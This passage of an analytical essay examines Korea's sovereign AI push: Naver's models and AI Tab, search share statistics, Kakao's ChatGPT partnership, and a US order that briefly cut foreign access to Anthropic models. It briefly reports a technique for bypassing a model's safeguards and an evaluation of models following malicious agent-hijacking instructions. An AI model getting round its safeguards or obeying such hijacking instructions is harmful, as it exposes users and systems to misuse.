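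Experts disagreed about the rule. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University told DigitalToday that a project meant to supply national infrastructure could not risk technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thought the right to modify and run a model mattered more than whether its developer had trained every part from scratch. For security of supply, Kyung-jeon Lee has the better argument, since Alibaba cannot easily take back an encoder that Naver has downloaded under an open licence. But if the purpose is to ensure that Korean engineers can build every part themselves, the ministry's rule makes sense.

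Naver has since built the missing part. In June 2026 it released an image encoder trained from random starting weights on Korean and English pictures and captions, along with its own audio encoder. NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) reports that well-known foreign encoders scored close to zero on its Korean image tests, while the new one did well. The tests are Naver's own, and the encoders used for comparison were trained mainly on English, but the results suggest that Korean data may still make a large difference in reading Korean signs or recognising Korean products, where foreign developers have put in less effort.

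In August 2026 LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced again. The ministry cut Motif Technologies, which had taken the reopened place, although its model scored highest of the four in independent testing by Artificial Analysis, with 47 against 37, 35 and 31. A place in the competition is therefore not a simple measure of general ability, which is also a reason not to read too much into Naver's removal. Naver lost its place over an image encoder, not its Korean text or benchmark scores.

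### Korean models without a Korean search engine

The three companies that advanced are still a problem for Lee's argument. LG makes electronics and chemicals, SK Telecom runs a mobile network, and Upstage is a start-up. None had a search business comparable to Naver's when the competition began, yet the ministry judged all three companies' models good enough to continue. A company therefore does not need Naver's search data to build a capable Korean model.

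A search service might still be useful, and Upstage seems to see value in one. It plans to improve its models with the help of Daum, Naver's old rival, and already lists Daum's operator, AXZ, among the partners that supplied expertise and evaluation. But Upstage built its models before turning to search, so Daum looks more like a source of improvements and users than a requirement for building models.

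This is encouraging for Korea as a whole, because the country has several possible suppliers of capable Korean models. It would have had only one if such models had required Naver's archive. The suppliers' success depends on engineers, processors and public money, which have little to do with how Naver stayed ahead of Google in search.

Naver's weak point is its supply of processors. One criticism of sovereign AI is that it can deepen dependence on American infrastructure, because each larger model needs more American chips. Naver replies that it trains and controls its own models. These claims can both be true, because a company that holds a model's weights can keep running it on machines it already owns, even if a foreign supplier cuts it off, but cannot train a much larger successor without more processors. Naver has relied on Nvidia for processors from the start, and trained HyperCLOVA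 on 1,024 Nvidia chips in 2021.

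## Whether Naver's users follow it into AI

Naver first offered its language models to the public as separate products. It launched CLOVA X, a chatbot like ChatGPT, in August 2023, and soon afterwards Cue, a search service that wrote an answer instead of listing links. A year later, neither had drawn the response Naver expected, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year Since HyperClovaX Launch... Naver Search Market Share Declines*. Lee Gyu-lee's *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition* (2026) reports that Naver closed both in April 2026.

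Tens of millions of people already searched on Naver, but that habit was not enough to make Koreans adopt its chatbot. Naver's AI services may have been too weak, since GPT-4 beat HyperCLOVA X on most subjects, or people may never have got used to opening them.

In March 2025 Naver launched AI Briefing, which places an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results. In October 2025 it added a version for health questions that draws on large hospitals, public institutions and academic societies. *Google surpasses Naver in monthly active users in Korea for 1st time* (Nam, 2026) reports that summaries appeared on about 20% of integrated searches in the first quarter of 2026, and that Naver planned to double this share by the end of the year. The share depends more on Naver's choices than on its users', because summaries appear without users asking for them.

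AI Tab is a better test, because people have to choose it. They can ask questions in ordinary sentences and then follow up. Naver opened a trial version to subscribers of its membership scheme in late April 2026 and the full service to everyone in June. The trial had 3 million monthly users within a month, according to *AI reshapes Korea's search market as Naver surges and Daum plots comeback* (Park, 2026). Subscribers clicked on follow-up questions about 25% of the time.

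After about two months, 4 million people had used AI Tab at least once. That is a quick start, but it is less than a tenth of the number who open Naver's app each month, and it includes anyone who has since stopped using AI Tab. The count also ends at about when Naver opened AI Tab to non-subscribers, so it is weak evidence about the wider public.

### From an answer to a purchase

Naver's clearest advantage over a general chatbot is that a user can go from a question to a purchase without leaving Naver. Suppose someone wants a pushchair that weighs under 7 kilograms, fits in a small car and costs less than 300,000 won. The language model turns the request into search conditions and sends them to Naver's shopping service, which returns products with their current prices. Buyers' reviews add details that sellers leave out, such as whether the folded pushchair fits in the boot, and records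 of past purchases can help rank the products. The model then writes a comparison, and the user can buy one of the pushchairs. The purchase and any review add to the data available for the next buyer.

In July 2026 Naver launched a shopping agent, software that searches for products, compares them and helps the user buy them. An agent could handle restaurant bookings in much the same way, using reviews to learn about the food and the booking system to find free tables. Naver plans an agent that can start from a photograph and go on to a booking or a purchase.

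AI Tab runs on a light version of HyperCLOVA X. Naver included data from its specialised services from the first stage of training, according to *AI탭 꺼낸 네이버, '실행형 AI 검색' 본격화..."다음은 멀티모달* (주, 2026). The model had a small lead over comparable foreign models, scoring 108 against their average of 100, on a test of searching, buying and booking that Naver designed around its own services.

A foreign chatbot could write a similar comparison from public web pages, but without Naver's agreement it could not use Naver's purchase records or complete a payment on Naver. Competition in shopping is closer to how Naver beat Google than competition in training models is, because the useful facts change daily and Naver controls access to them. But Naver's advantage in shopping comes from the shops and their customers rather than from its model.

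Naver reports that AI answers already make its advertising more valuable. In its second-quarter 2026 results, it said that advertisements in AI Briefing cost 30% more per click than ordinary search advertisements and that users clicked on them over 30% more often. At those rates, Naver would earn about 70% more revenue each time it shows one (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69). Naver also said that clicks on these advertisements led to a purchase more than three times as often.

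These are Naver's own figures, and the comparison may not be fair. Naver decides which searches get a summary. If it put advertisements on searches by people who were already close to buying, that choice would explain much of the difference. In August Nam still described advertising in AI Briefing as a plan, so the results may come from an early trial.

### A rising search share and a growing ChatGPT

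InternetTrend's figures show that Naver's share fell in 2023 and again in 2024, then recovered. In the table, the figures up to May 2023 come from Jeong's *Naver raises S.Korean market lead thanks to LLM HyperCLOVA X* (2023), those for 2024 from Asia Business Daily, the 2025 average from The Asia Business Daily and the latest from 유.

| Period | Naver | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 63.8% | 26.3% |
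| May 2023 | 55.7% | 34.8% |
| 1 January 2024 | 61.96% | 28.30% |
| 31 July 2024 | 56.46% | 35.48% |
| 2025 average | 62.86% | 29.55% |
| First half of 2026 | 64.28% | 28.37% |

Korean newspapers tend to attribute each shift in search share to a new AI product, often on thin evidence. Jeong credits HyperCLOVA X with raising Naver's share from 56% in July 2023 to 58.5% in August. But Naver launched the model on 24 August, when InternetTrend put Naver's share at 56.11%. For the launch to explain the rise, Naver's share would have had to average about 66% over the last eight days of the month. Its share then fell in the first half of 2024, while CLOVA X and Cue were both running.

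The later recovery fits the timing of AI Briefing and AI Tab somewhat better. Park puts Naver's average share at 63.82% from January 2026 until the AI Tab trial began, and at 66.34% over the next seven weeks. Only subscribers could use AI Tab for most of those seven weeks, so it probably did not cause the whole rise.

The recovery also looks smaller over a full year. 유 compares Naver's 64.28% share in the first half of 2026 with 61.82% in the second half of 2025, a gain of almost 2.5 percentage points. Judging by the 2025 average, Naver had about 63.9% in the first half of that year, so it gained only about 0.4 points in twelve months.

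Park also reports a share of 81.34% "as of May 24". This is probably a single-day figure, since the average for the seven weeks around it was 66.34%, and it does not represent Naver's usual share.

The app figures from Mobile Index look worse for Naver. In July 2026, 47.02 million people opened the Google app and 46.84 million opened Naver's. Google led for the first time since Mobile Index began counting in March 2021, though only by 177,837 people. Naver had not lost users. Its count had stayed between 43 and 47 million since January 2023, while Google's had passed 40 million only in May 2025.

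South Korea has about 52 million people, so most of them now open both apps at least once a month. The counts do not show which app they use more, and Google's app comes preinstalled on Android phones. Some in the industry credit AI search for Google's growth, but Nam notes that the data do not show Google's Gemini caused it.

ChatGPT is growing much faster than either. Its app had 16.46 million monthly users in July and 18.76 million in October, 43.8% more than a year earlier. Anthropic's Claude app had about 2.1 million in October, roughly 15 times as many as a year before. The ZDNet Korea column *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* (2026), by Lee Seung-hyun (이승현), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, gives a higher figure for ChatGPT of 23.45 million in April but does not name a tracker. If the figures were comparable, ChatGPT would have lost 7 million users by July, which is hard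 to believe. The April figure was probably counted differently.

Naver's search share can rise even as people move to ChatGPT, because search trackers don't count ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Koreans ask 60 questions on Naver and 40 on Google. A year later, 10 of the Naver questions and 15 of the Google questions go to ChatGPT instead. Naver now has 50 of the remaining 75 searches, so its share has risen from 60% to 67% even though it handles a sixth fewer searches. Something like this could happen if people mainly ask chatbots about programming or schoolwork and still look for restaurants on Naver.

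AI summaries may distort the search figures too, because referral counts miss searches that end on the search engine's own page. Both Google and Naver show summaries, so it is unclear which company's share the counts understate more.

Naver sees chatbots as complementing search. 변 offers some support for this, reporting that the number of people using both the Naver and ChatGPT apps rose 4.7 times in the year to January 2026. But so many Koreans use Naver's app that almost anyone who starts using ChatGPT will count as a user of both. The increase suggests that people keep Naver when they take up ChatGPT, but they may ask Naver fewer questions. Kim Gyeong-oe's account implies that they ask ChatGPT first and then check the facts on Naver, in which case Naver still gets the visit but ChatGPT gives the first answer.

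### A Korean messenger with an American model

Kakao has had a similar experience to Naver's. It runs KakaoTalk, a messenger with nearly 50 million users in Korea. In October 2026 it closed its separate AI app, Kanana, about 17 months after opening a trial version. But by the end of June, about 13 million people had signed up for ChatGPT for Kakao, which offers OpenAI's chatbot inside KakaoTalk. That is about a quarter of KakaoTalk's users, though some may have tried it only once.

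Kakao is still developing its own AI. It is testing an assistant, Kanana Space, that people can call up in KakaoTalk to send messages, manage their schedules and search the web. It is also testing a feature that recommends a gift and completes the purchase. Chung Shin-a, the chief executive, said Kakao could reach 10 million monthly AI users by the end of 2026, but the company does not aim to break even on AI until 2028.

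By offering ChatGPT, Kakao can keep its users while relying on foreign technology, as Yahoo Japan did with Google's search engine. Naver's AI Tab runs on HyperCLOVA X, so its users are using a Korean model. But they come for the reviews, prices and payments, which Naver could still offer if it switched to an American model. AI Tab could therefore succeed even if Koreans have no particular preference for a Korean model.

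### Models that nobody abroad can switch off

Some advocates of sovereign AI want the government, the armed forces, banks and essential industries to have AI that another country cannot cut off. Their case does not depend on consumers preferring Korean models. Until recently, the danger of a cutoff was mostly hypothetical.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for approved partners defending computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed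 available.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other models could also find.

Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency lost the access to Mythos they had received earlier that month, according to Nam's *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). Other Korean services were not immediately interrupted, but the industry was alarmed, according to 이데일리's *'미토스 차단'에 비상 걸린 판교* (2026).

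The US government withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that neither model needed an export licence any longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with the government to restore it to partners abroad. An update the next day said access to both models was restored, but did not mention the Korean partners.

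Anthropic also promised to give the US government earlier access to powerful new models for testing and to quickly share information about misuse. Kim Jae-soo (김재수), a former head of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, argues in *AI 패권 전쟁, '필수불가결 AI'로 승부하라* (2026) that foreign users now have access only with American permission. According to DW, the US government also asked OpenAI to initially limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

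In a column, Lee Seung-hyun describes how Korea could protect itself against another such order. If a foreign model stopped, essential systems in government, finance, defence and industry would keep running on a Korean one, perhaps less well. Public contracts would require that buyers be able to switch models, and Korea would test foreign models before adopting them. Lee adds that much everyday work does not need the best model.

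The June order only partly supports this argument. It lasted less than three weeks and affected models that were three days old. An organisation that could fall back on one of Anthropic's earlier models would have lost little. But the order took effect immediately and made no exception for allies, and a longer one covering every American model would do far more damage.

A Korean substitute would also have to match the abilities of the model that the Korean organisations lost, which could find software vulnerabilities at an expert level. Being good at summarising documents in Korean would not be enough. Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, told Nam that it would be extremely difficult for the government's project to replace the leading models. Lim wants Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure access to them.

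Foreign models with downloadable weights are a cheaper safeguard, because nobody can easily withdraw a copy that a Korean organisation already has. Lee Seung-hyun objects that it is hard to check what Chinese weights contain. The column cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack an agent. Developers might also stop releasing new versions. *폭탄이 된 '빌려 쓰는 AI'…'소버린 AI'가 답이다* (최은수, 2026) cites a Reuters report that China was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. These are good reasons to want a Korean model for the most sensitive systems, but weaker reasons to insist on one everywhere.

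The case for a national backup is that a foreign AI service might stop. It would be just as strong if Google had taken over Korean search, and ChatGPT's popularity does not refute it. Naver had to persuade Koreans to choose it when they could use either search engine, whereas a ministry or a bank would pay for a backup even if it preferred the foreign service. The backup model has to be good enough for the job, under Korean control and able to run on machines already in the country. LG, SK Telecom or Upstage could supply one without owning a popular portal.

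A backup is harder to pay for without consumers, because Ha's plan relied on their subscriptions to replace public support. A model that few people use would depend on the government and a few large customers to fund every new version. Government funding is not secure. In September 2026, after a news report that the government was about to scrap its model project, Bae had to say publicly that it would continue.
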